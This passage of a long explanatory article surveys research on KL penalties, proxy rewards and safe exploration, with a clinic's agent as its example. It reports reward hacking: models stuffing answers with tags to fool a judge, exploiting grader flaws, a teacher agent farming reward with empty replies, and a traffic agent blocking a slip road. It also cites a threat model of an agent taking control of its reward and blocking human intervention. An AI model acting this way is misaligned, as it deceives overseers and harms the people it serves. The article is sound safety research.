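| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made one model worse and hardly affected the other when an exact check graded the answers, but with a judge, it could determine whether a model improved or got much worse. In the runs without a safeguard, models filled their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that disrupted the judge's scoring. The difference between 1.9% and 55.5% is hard to dismiss, even though the models are tiny by current standards and the results for the larger one appear to come from single runs.

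Developers of much larger models have also abandoned the penalty. Lambert reports that the team behind the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have no reference policy. While training TMax, an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe.

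For agents like this, the more urgent problem is often divergence between the model being trained and the slightly older version that chose the actions it learns from. This can happen when a task takes twenty or more turns and developers update the model before it finishes. Lambert's team found no instability in tasks under five turns but increasing trouble beyond ten. New training methods ignore tokens on which the two versions disagree too much.

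A KL penalty that ties a model to a recent copy of itself limits how far the model can move in one update, but not how far it can eventually move from human behaviour. These two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because both can use KL divergence. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing a KL penalty made a standard training method collapse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Those models learned from scratch, and the penalty tied each one to a recent copy of itself, so the result shows that the penalty can stabilize training but not whether staying close to human behaviour is useful.

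Models trained without an anchor may still stay close to the original model. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces, so it tends to find solutions near its starting point. Lambert cites a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of their earlier abilities models forgot. Reinforcement learning produced less divergence and less forgetting than training on worked examples. Lambert also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to navigate with compass directions and tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitating examples cut it to 1.3%.

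Exact checks can still reward the wrong thing. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder maths problems with no safeguard, its accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest fifth, it kept improving slightly. The model had concentrated on problems where reward was easy to get, though none of its answers had fooled the check.

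Most of this evidence is about accuracy, stability and forgetting, so we learn little from it about whether an unanchored agent is more likely to damage something that nobody thought to put in the reward, like the vase in the robot's path. Solving a maths problem puts nothing like that at risk, but a clinic's agent could do many kinds of harm that its reward leaves out. That reward would also usually resemble the judge's grades more than the exact check. No program can check at the end of a video visit whether withholding an antibiotic was right, so the developers' reasons for dropping the penalty in mathematics don't apply to the agent that learns from star ratings.

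## Why can an agent stay close to human data and still act as no human would?

An agent can stay close to its reference policy and still behave unlike any person, because the reference policy is only a model of people. In unfamiliar situations, the model gives some probability to actions that no person would take, and training for reward can favor those actions. Even if the model were perfect, small changes in what an agent does could gradually lead it into situations that people would have avoided.

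### What an imitator cannot rule out

In the earlier example, a common cough remedy is dangerous for patients on a medicine newer than the clinic's records. Clinicians would never recommend the remedy to these patients, but the imitator has no records of such patients. It assigns a probability of 99.9% to the hypothesis that clinicians never recommend the remedy to them, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that clinicians always do.

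An agent that always recommends the remedy has an infinite KL divergence from the real clinicians, but its divergence from this imitator is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. That total is the same for ten of these patients or ten thousand, because the imitator predicts each decision from all the earlier ones, including the agent's own. The first recommendation raises the imitator's probability for the "always" hypothesis to 1, so it predicts every later recommendation with certainty and the divergence stops growing. If the imitator had instead given each recommendation an independent 0.1% chance, the divergence over ten thousand patients would have been about 69,000 nats.

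Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that good imitators will generally have this weakness. Part of the reason is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Developers train an imitator to give high probability to whatever people did, which keeps people's divergence from the imitator small. Suppose clinicians never take some action and the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The clinicians' divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores well. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly will take the action 1% of the time, and its divergence from the clinicians is infinite.

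### The price of switching

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrators' actions. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, which favours simple explanations. Weight then shifts towards the programs that predicted the demonstrations well. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

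Now suppose something happens that has never happened before in the agent's history. According to Theorem 1, there is then a policy that earns almost as much reward as the agent's model of the world allows, and whose total KL divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is less than

$$\bigl(K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d\bigr)\ln 2\ \text{nats}$$

Each *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something: the reward (*U*), the new event (*E*) and a number that sets how much reward to aim for (*u*). The constant *d* covers a little extra code, and doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent runs. (The paper prints a division by log 2, but its proof gives the multiplication shown here.)

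The proof builds an altered copy of every program the imitator gives weight to. Each copy behaves exactly like its original until the event happens, then searches for a high-reward plan and follows it. The alteration adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in brackets, so each copy starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. The demonstrations can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the event. When the event happens, the copies together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, and they all predict the high-reward plan. The plan is therefore at most 2^Δ times as likely under the agent's policy as under the imitator, so the logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ ln 2.

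The proof does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved. A high-reward plan may be very complicated to carry out, but "find the plan with the most reward" is a short instruction, and the imitator gives more weight to short programs. An agent with a fixed lifetime budget for departing from the imitator also uses none of it while copying, so it can save the whole budget until a suitable event occurs.

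How much this matters depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward by taking control of whatever assigns it and preventing people from intervening. They think it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies like this achieve near-maximal reward permanently, but this is an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove. If the best way to earn reward is to solve maths problems correctly, a weak constraint does little harm.

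Whether this can happen also depends on the budget. A lifetime limit of 20 nats corresponds to only 29 bits of extra program, fewer than four characters of text, which seems too short to describe a reward, an event and a search. A limit that strict might work, although the theorem doesn't prove it. But an agent allowed 10 nats per answer could accumulate 10,000 nats over a thousand answers in one continuous history, enough for more than 14,000 bits.

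### Why more data barely helps

More demonstrations make the imitator better in familiar situations, but they affect the bound only by raising *K(E)*, since a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. The recent event probably takes longer to describe, but not enormously longer.

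They prove that, as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come rises more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, which is already almost flat. The proof uses the clock as a source of new events that are simple to describe. For example, "the clinic's billionth decision" takes only a few words to describe, and it can't be in the record until it happens. However long the record gets, some later number will have a short description.

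A record that stops before the billionth decision can't prove that clinicians won't change their habits at that point, though it would be odd if they did. More ordinary surprises are common. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Choosing another measure of distance can make things worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could move ten percentage points of probability onto whatever earned the most reward, even if the imitation were perfect and the demonstrators would never do it. A limit on KL divergence would exclude anything to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, though a careful imitator rarely assigns zero probability to anything.

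### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Mixtral, without further training, also served as the reference policy for the teacher.

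The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as most developers do. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a hard limit on total divergence per conversation, which they raised gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

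The agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher's lines were empty, the student's tended to be empty too, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silent turns use very few tokens, so an agent could collect many of these half-points before the conversation ended. The agents with 20 nats also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for still more turns. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence.

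Most of the penalty came from the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to another, so the agent incurred almost no further penalty by continuing. This is the same effect as in the cough example.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the teacher that had moved less from Mixtral, and found it less simple.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
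|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. An agent with a small divergence per token may still have changed its behaviour completely near the start.

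A difference of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't measure how often such conversations occur. A model trained on large amounts of internet text may have seen many blank forms and broken transcripts.

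The experiment shows that an agent can push a real language model into a strange pattern by departing once from what the model predicts, and then continue the pattern with little further departure. But it leaves out the most worrying part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, so the result doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations either, and the agent did nothing worse than ignore a student.

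A heavier penalty can prevent such behaviour, but it may also prevent learning. In coding tests reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited flaws in its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but under each set of instructions, the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training.

### An imitator that asks for help

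As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent to a more pessimistic imitator, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described in 2022. This imitator keeps a shortlist of hypotheses about the demonstrator. To make the list, a hypothesis must have at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list gives it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

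For an ordinary bronchitis patient, one hypothesis might give antibiotics a 24% chance and another 26%. The imitator would then prescribe antibiotics 24% of the time, prescribe nothing 74% of the time, and ask a clinician the other 2%. For the patient on the new medicine, the two hypotheses are "never recommend the remedy" and "always recommend it". If both are on the list, every action gets a probability of zero, so the imitator is certain to ask a clinician. One answer settles the question for later patients.

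This supports a strong guarantee if the true description of the demonstrator is one of the hypotheses and stays on the shortlist. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because it always takes the lowest probability on the list. So any policy within, say, 5 nats of the imitator is also within 5 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent with a finite budget can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

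The true hypothesis stays on the list only if the list is long enough. To keep the chance of ever losing it below 1%, α must be less than 1% of the true hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight was one in a million, α must be below one in a hundred million. The imitator then has to consider very unlikely hypotheses and will ask for help more often.

The requests do become rarer. The 2022 paper proved that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results forever, the total is finite. That is encouraging but fairly weak. It would allow an imitator to ask with a probability of 6% at its thousandth decision and 0.4% at its millionth, having made some 6,600 requests along the way, and the total number of requests could still grow without limit. A hospital might well accept this, though it would need a clinician on call who could answer before the patient came to harm.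 (The next section describes agents that hand control to a mentor while they learn.)

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can build the imitator as described, because it has to weigh every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. A developer could train several ordinary imitators and take the lowest probability that any of them gives, but models trained on the same records may miss the same possibilities. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

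The guarantee also restricts useful departures. People can often recognise a good result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, such as the laboratory work behind a new malaria drug. The robot arm learned to move along several axes at once, which its teachers never did. With a pessimistic anchor, it would have avoided such movements or asked the teachers about each one. Cohen and colleagues accept this restriction, and expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best that an unrestricted agent could achieve.

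### Small changes that add up

Even if an agent closely copies human decisions, a penalty that measures each decision separately is an incomplete safeguard, because small differences can add up. Suppose that each day clinicians have a 0.1% chance of choosing a dose that permanently harms a given patient, while an agent has a 0.5% chance. The KL divergence of the agent's decisions from the clinicians' is only 0.004 nats a day. After a year, about 31% of the clinicians' patients would have been permanently harmed, compared with 84% of the agent's.

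Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement. Their result covers penalties that depend on the average difference between two policies' action probabilities, including KL divergence and a large family of similar measures. For each such penalty, they construct a case in which the agent's penalised score goes up while the true outcome gets worse. The agent only doubles the frequency of a rare action, but that action leads to a state the agent can never leave.

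They propose comparing *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, usually with less weight on the distant future. In the dosing example, the agent's patients spend much more time in the harmed state, so the occupancy measures differ greatly even though the daily decisions are similar.

For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two approaches give the same KL divergence, because its situation is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens can lead to any particular text. They differ when an agent acts on something that responds, such as a patient's body or a website.

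### Proxies that work on familiar ground

Laidlaw and colleagues also define a reasonable proxy reward more precisely. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, a number above zero, across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

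Under this definition, the proxy can be very wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. The traffic agent, which controlled a few of the cars, found one such situation. It learned to stop a car on a motorway slip road, so the drivers blocked behind it never reached their destinations. Average speed still rose, because cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic.

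The definition leads to a guarantee. Write G for the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward, measured the same way, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

Here μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference policy, and χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between them. If the expression is above zero, the agent has truly improved. A higher correlation reduces the penalty for divergence, and a correlation of 1 removes it.

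Chi-squared divergence penalizes increases in rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does, because it averages the ratio of new to old frequency instead of the logarithm of that ratio. As the last section calculated, a KL budget of one nat lets an agent raise the frequency of a behaviour from one in a million to about 9.5%. That change has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the agent would have to raise the proxy reward by 41 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true improvement.

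Chi-squared divergence would also penalize the switch in the cough example much more heavily. Always recommending the remedy has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. Neither team tested whether this heavier penalty would protect an agent anchored to an uncertain imitator. The penalty would also apply to a rare action that happened to be right.

The guarantee also requires that the agent never do anything the reference policy would never do, since the divergence is otherwise infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some cases a better policy exists, but no policy can bring the formula's value above zero. An agent trained to maximise that value would then have no reason to depart from the reference policy.

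### The blood glucose test

To use the method, a developer needs to estimate how much more often the agent visits a situation than the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The more strongly its output indicates that a situation and action came from the agent, the more reward the agent loses. The developer alternates between updating the discriminator and the agent.

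One of the five simulated test settings was blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes, who need regular insulin. The true reward was a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. If an agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each dose, it can stay close to that policy while its patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

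The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How the agent was trained | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no anchor | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

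The ordinary KL penalty prevented a disaster but brought no improvement. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the agent achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Using KL divergence to compare occupancy measures worked almost as well, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing occupancy measures rather than from using chi-squared.

The benefit varied a lot between settings. In the traffic simulation, a KL penalty on actions gave about 70% of the possible improvement, and the new method gave 84%. In a simulated pandemic, where the agent chose the level of lockdown and the proxy ignored political costs, the best anchored agent achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

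These figures are probably optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one that scored best on the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't know. The glucose test is also weak evidence about departing from doctors' practice. The patients were simulated, and the reference policy was a network trained to imitate a standard control formula, which sets the insulin dose from glucose readings. Each round of training also used fresh runs of the reference policy, which are easy to get from a simulator but not from a hospital.

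When the best policy is far from the reference policy, there may be no good penalty weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that, in such cases, an occupancy penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking often stopped the improvement too, with both KL and chi-squared divergence. The paper's own method needs no safe policy to copy because it screens suspicious experiences before the agent learns from them. However, it works only if the screening component can already rank reward hacking below honest behaviour.

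### Planning for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the idea of a correlated proxy further. If a developer knows only that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward, then many different rewards could be the true one. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They also worked out what the worst reward would be for any given policy, which leaves the agent maximising

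$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

This resembles the earlier guarantee, except that it subtracts the square of the proxy gain from the divergence. It does so because some of the agent's movement went into raising the proxy, and the known correlation already limits the harm from that part. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the guaranteed true gain is 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 under the earlier formula.

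Liu, Sun and Zheng also noticed that the original method trained its discriminator too little, so the agent could still visit places that the reference policy never went. They therefore tested the original method with a better-trained discriminator as well. These are their results for glucose control:

| | Health score (thousands) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −79.7 | 0 |
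| Original method | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| Original method, better discriminator | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Robust method | −48.2 | −1.7 |

The robust method has by far the best worst-case score of the three trained agents, but almost three quarters of its advantage over the original came from training the discriminator properly. The true health scores are nearly the same. The reference policy's worst-case score is zero by definition, because it is compared with itself and so shows no gain and no departure. A developer who cared only about the worst case would therefore have kept the reference policy unchanged.

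The results also depend heavily on the correlation the developer assumes. Liu, Sun and Zheng used 0.9 for glucose control, which they chose using the worst-case score, without looking at the true reward. At 0.8, the health score would have been −33.3, much better than any in the table. At 0.6 it was −95.9, and at 0.1 it was −169.3, both worse than the reference policy. These two scores are strange, because assuming a weaker correlation should make the agent more cautious. An agent could always get a worst-case score of zero by copying the reference policy, so the training evidently failed to find even that solution.

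A hospital could estimate the correlation by having specialists score a sample of past decisions and comparing their scores with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest calculating a range from such a sample and using the lower end to be safe. But the sample would cover only what the hospital already does, so it couldn't show how the proxy behaves outside that practice. The discriminator has a similar limitation. In the glucose test it never flagged anything as outside the reference policy's experience, and the researchers suspect it may have failed to recognise rare events.

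## Can an agent explore beyond demonstrations without irreversible harm?

An agent can explore without risking irreversible harm only if somebody gives it information about danger that it didn't get by trial and error. That might be a controller known to be safe, a mentor who can take over, or an assurance that doing nothing is harmless. Starting from a safe controller, a remote-controlled race car learned to roughly double its reward while staying within its safety limit. But the car could return to the start after each attempt, and for agents that get only one attempt, researchers mainly have proofs, some of which concern agents that no computer could run.

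### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the choice is final. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two actions, so any rule that leads it to Heaven would lead it to Hell if the outcomes were swapped.

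A clinic's agent might have to decide whether to try a drug that nobody has given to patients with a certain fatal liver disease. The drug could cure them or kill them sooner. The agent can't tell which from past records, but if it always refuses to try the drug, patients could die of a curable disease.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible harm by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. A chess program, for example, can start a new game after each loss. Some researchers instead judge an agent only by how well it acts from its current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent permanently stuck in a terrible situation passes this test, because all the actions left to it are equally bad.

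Even that lenient standard is dangerous to aim for. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent certain to meet that standard eventually in any world a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated.

Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 50 attempts. There is a possible world that looks exactly like the real one so far, but in which the 51st attempt leads to Heaven. In that world the agent would fall short of the best available reward forever, so it wouldn't meet the standard. It therefore has to keep trying everything, without end. If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The agent survives only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which the researchers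 count as incapacitation, since any capable agent in the real world has that ability. (The proof assumes that the real world never offers near-perfect rewards forever.)

An agent that maximises expected reward, given its beliefs, may at some point decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter find this reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. But such an agent may stop exploring before it has found a good policy, and its initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or walks into them.

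### Small changes to a safe controller

The most cautious way to explore is to start from a controller that already works and change its actions slightly. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, assumed they had a controller that was safe but far from optimal. They used simulations of parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a business.

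The agent first learns to imitate the controller. It stores examples of situations and the controller's actions, and in each new situation it copies the action from the most similar example. In the helicopter task, an imitator that had only 600,000 examples recorded from 100 of the controller's flights kept crashing, because its small errors took it to places where the controller had never been. The researchers therefore let the imitator act, but gave control back to the original controller whenever no stored example was close enough, and the agent stored what the controller did there. In two training runs on the parking task, the imitator was doing nearly all the driving after 40 to 50 attempts, and the car never hit anything.

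In the second stage, the agent adds random noise to its actions. It keeps a change only if the result was better than expected and the whole attempt earned close to the best total reward so far. The original controller still takes over in unfamiliar situations. The amount of noise is the "risk parameter". García and Fernández advise starting with a tiny value and raising it until the agent performs well or the damage becomes too great.

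That advice implies that some damage will occur, which is consistent with earlier researchers' view that exploration can't avoid every accident. The method treats familiar situations as safe and assumes that similar actions have similar effects, which is false at the edge of a cliff. Small changes can also add up, as with repeated reference resets, because the agent adds new noise to actions it has already altered.

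### Giving demonstrated situations more credit

A looser approach lets the agent enter situations that the demonstrations don't cover, but lowers its estimate of how well it will do there. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) call their version SafeQIL in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The agent sees the reward for its task but not the safety costs, so it has to infer what is dangerous from people's demonstrations, which the method assumes are safe.

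Many learning agents estimate a *value* for each action, meaning the total reward they expect to follow from it. An agent can overestimate the value of an untested shortcut because it knows little about it. SafeQIL discourages the agent from valuing actions outside the demonstrated situations more highly than the most similar demonstrated step. A discriminator estimates how likely each situation is to have come from the demonstrations. The less likely it is, the larger the penalty for being there and the less the task reward counts, so an agent that has strayed does best by returning to situations like those demonstrated.

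The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks, with a person steering by keyboard. The table shows average reward, then safety cost, for the person, SafeQIL and a standard algorithm that optimized only for reward.

| Task | Person | SafeQIL | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
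| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that pursued reward alone. But the human demonstrator had no safety violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, so SafeQIL did not go beyond the demonstrations in any useful sense.

It is also unclear how much the limit on values contributes. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it in the first task, the average safety cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but it varied much more between training runs. They used only three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

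A more basic problem is that these costs come from tests after training. During training, the agent tried actions in the simulator, and nothing stopped it from causing harm. SafeQIL influences what the agent eventually learns to do, but a hospital couldn't let it learn that way on patients, because the harm could be irreversible.

### Widening the safe region

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the agent safe while it learns. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious *prior policy*, which might come from a simulator or old records. They assume this policy keeps the expected safety cost of each attempt within a fixed limit. The agent can measure the cost as it goes, and it also learns a model of how its actions affect the world.

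Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then letting the prior policy finish. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 3, and the model predicts 4 more. The sum of 7 is within the limit, but the model has little data about this part of the track, so the agent adds 5 for uncertainty. The total of 12 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over at once. After more attempts, the agent might add only 2 for uncertainty, for a total of 9, and could then take the same action.

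The agent does its riskier learning inside its own model. A simulated run ends whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives, as its reward, a low estimate of what that policy would have gone on to earn. The agent therefore looks for routes that are better than handing over control. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model's predictions are uncertain, so that it gathers the data needed to widen the safe region.

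Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent respects the limit in every attempt. They also bound its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The agent can therefore end up performing much better than the prior policy. The proofs assume that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions and that the agent knows in advance how abruptly those responses can change.

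The researchers trained prior policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then let SOOPER continue training in simulators with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. On the real race car, which had to steer round three tyres to reach a goal, it stayed within the limit in five repeated experiments and ended with roughly double the prior policy's reward.

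SOOPER would be harder to use in a hospital. It needs a prior policy that is known to be safe, and the safety of a policy learned from medical records is not obvious. The limit also applies to expected cost, so a policy could satisfy it while occasionally causing severe harm. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits, and learning without resets, for future work. A hospital could treat each new patient as a reset, but that would not undo any harm to the previous patient.

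### Doing nothing when unsure

Sometimes the only safe alternative is to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent whose policy works well on typical cases but may fail on unusual ones. In each case the agent can abstain, which always earns zero, or follow the policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's reward changes only gradually as cases become less typical.

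Caution is provably necessary when an agent explores. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, but if very unusual cases occur often enough, the expected loss from a single careless first attempt can be infinite.

They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every case the agent sees is extremely unusual. The policy might earn 1 each time, or it might lose more in one case than the agent could regain in the whole run. The agent could miss all the rewards by never trying the policy, or be ruined by trying it once. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, and no algorithm can guarantee good results in both worlds.

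Liaw and Plaut give a simple rule in which the agent always abstains outside a trusted region around the typical case. The region's radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, so an agent that expects a billion cases uses a radius 1.5 times as large as one that expects a million. Inside the region, the agent divides cases into small groups and follows its policy in each group until evidence shows that doing so is harmful. If the cases all come from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero.

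This rule suits bronchitis, where doing nothing is usually right, but not sepsis, where withholding a vasopressor can be fatal. Even for bronchitis, the agent learns by making mistakes that are harmful but tolerable over the whole run. The patient who suffers a loss would not consider it tolerable, but with enough cases, any single loss becomes tolerable over the whole run, a limitation that Liaw and Plaut acknowledge.

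### Asking a mentor

When doing nothing is dangerous, the agent can ask a mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn this way even when mistakes are permanent and it never sees exactly the same situation twice. It asks less and less often while doing almost as well as the mentor would have done from the same starting point.

The proof depends on an assumption called *local generalization*: advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *s*, and let π_m(s) be the mentor's choice there. Then for any two situations *s* and *s′*,

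$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi_m(s))-\mu(s,\pi_m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference between following the mentor's advice for this situation and using the advice for the other one. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*.

For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues would say that the spots are not really similar and that a good measure of distance should place them far apart. This preserves the assumption that similar cases carry similar risks, but designing such a measure takes a lot of work.

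The agent first predicts what the mentor would advise, then finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor gave that advice. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also asks about some familiar situations at random to improve its predictions.

Let *T* be the number of decisions and *n* the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues set the distance threshold at T^(−1/(n+1)) and ask enough random questions to keep the number of wrong predictions to about T^(1/(2n+2)). When the agent acts on a wrong prediction, it is borrowing advice from within the threshold distance, so it adds at most *L* times that distance to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore about

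$$L\cdot T^{-1/(n+1)}\cdot T^{1/(2n+2)}=L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

The added risk shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The agent can lose at most all *T* rewards in a catastrophe, so its regret compared with the mentor is at most about *T* times the added risk, or L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions grows with the same power of *T*. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per decision and the share of decisions that need a question approach zero.

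They can approach it extremely slowly. The next table omits the constants and uses the power of *T* to show how the questions depend on the number of features.

| Features | Share of a million decisions needing a question | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

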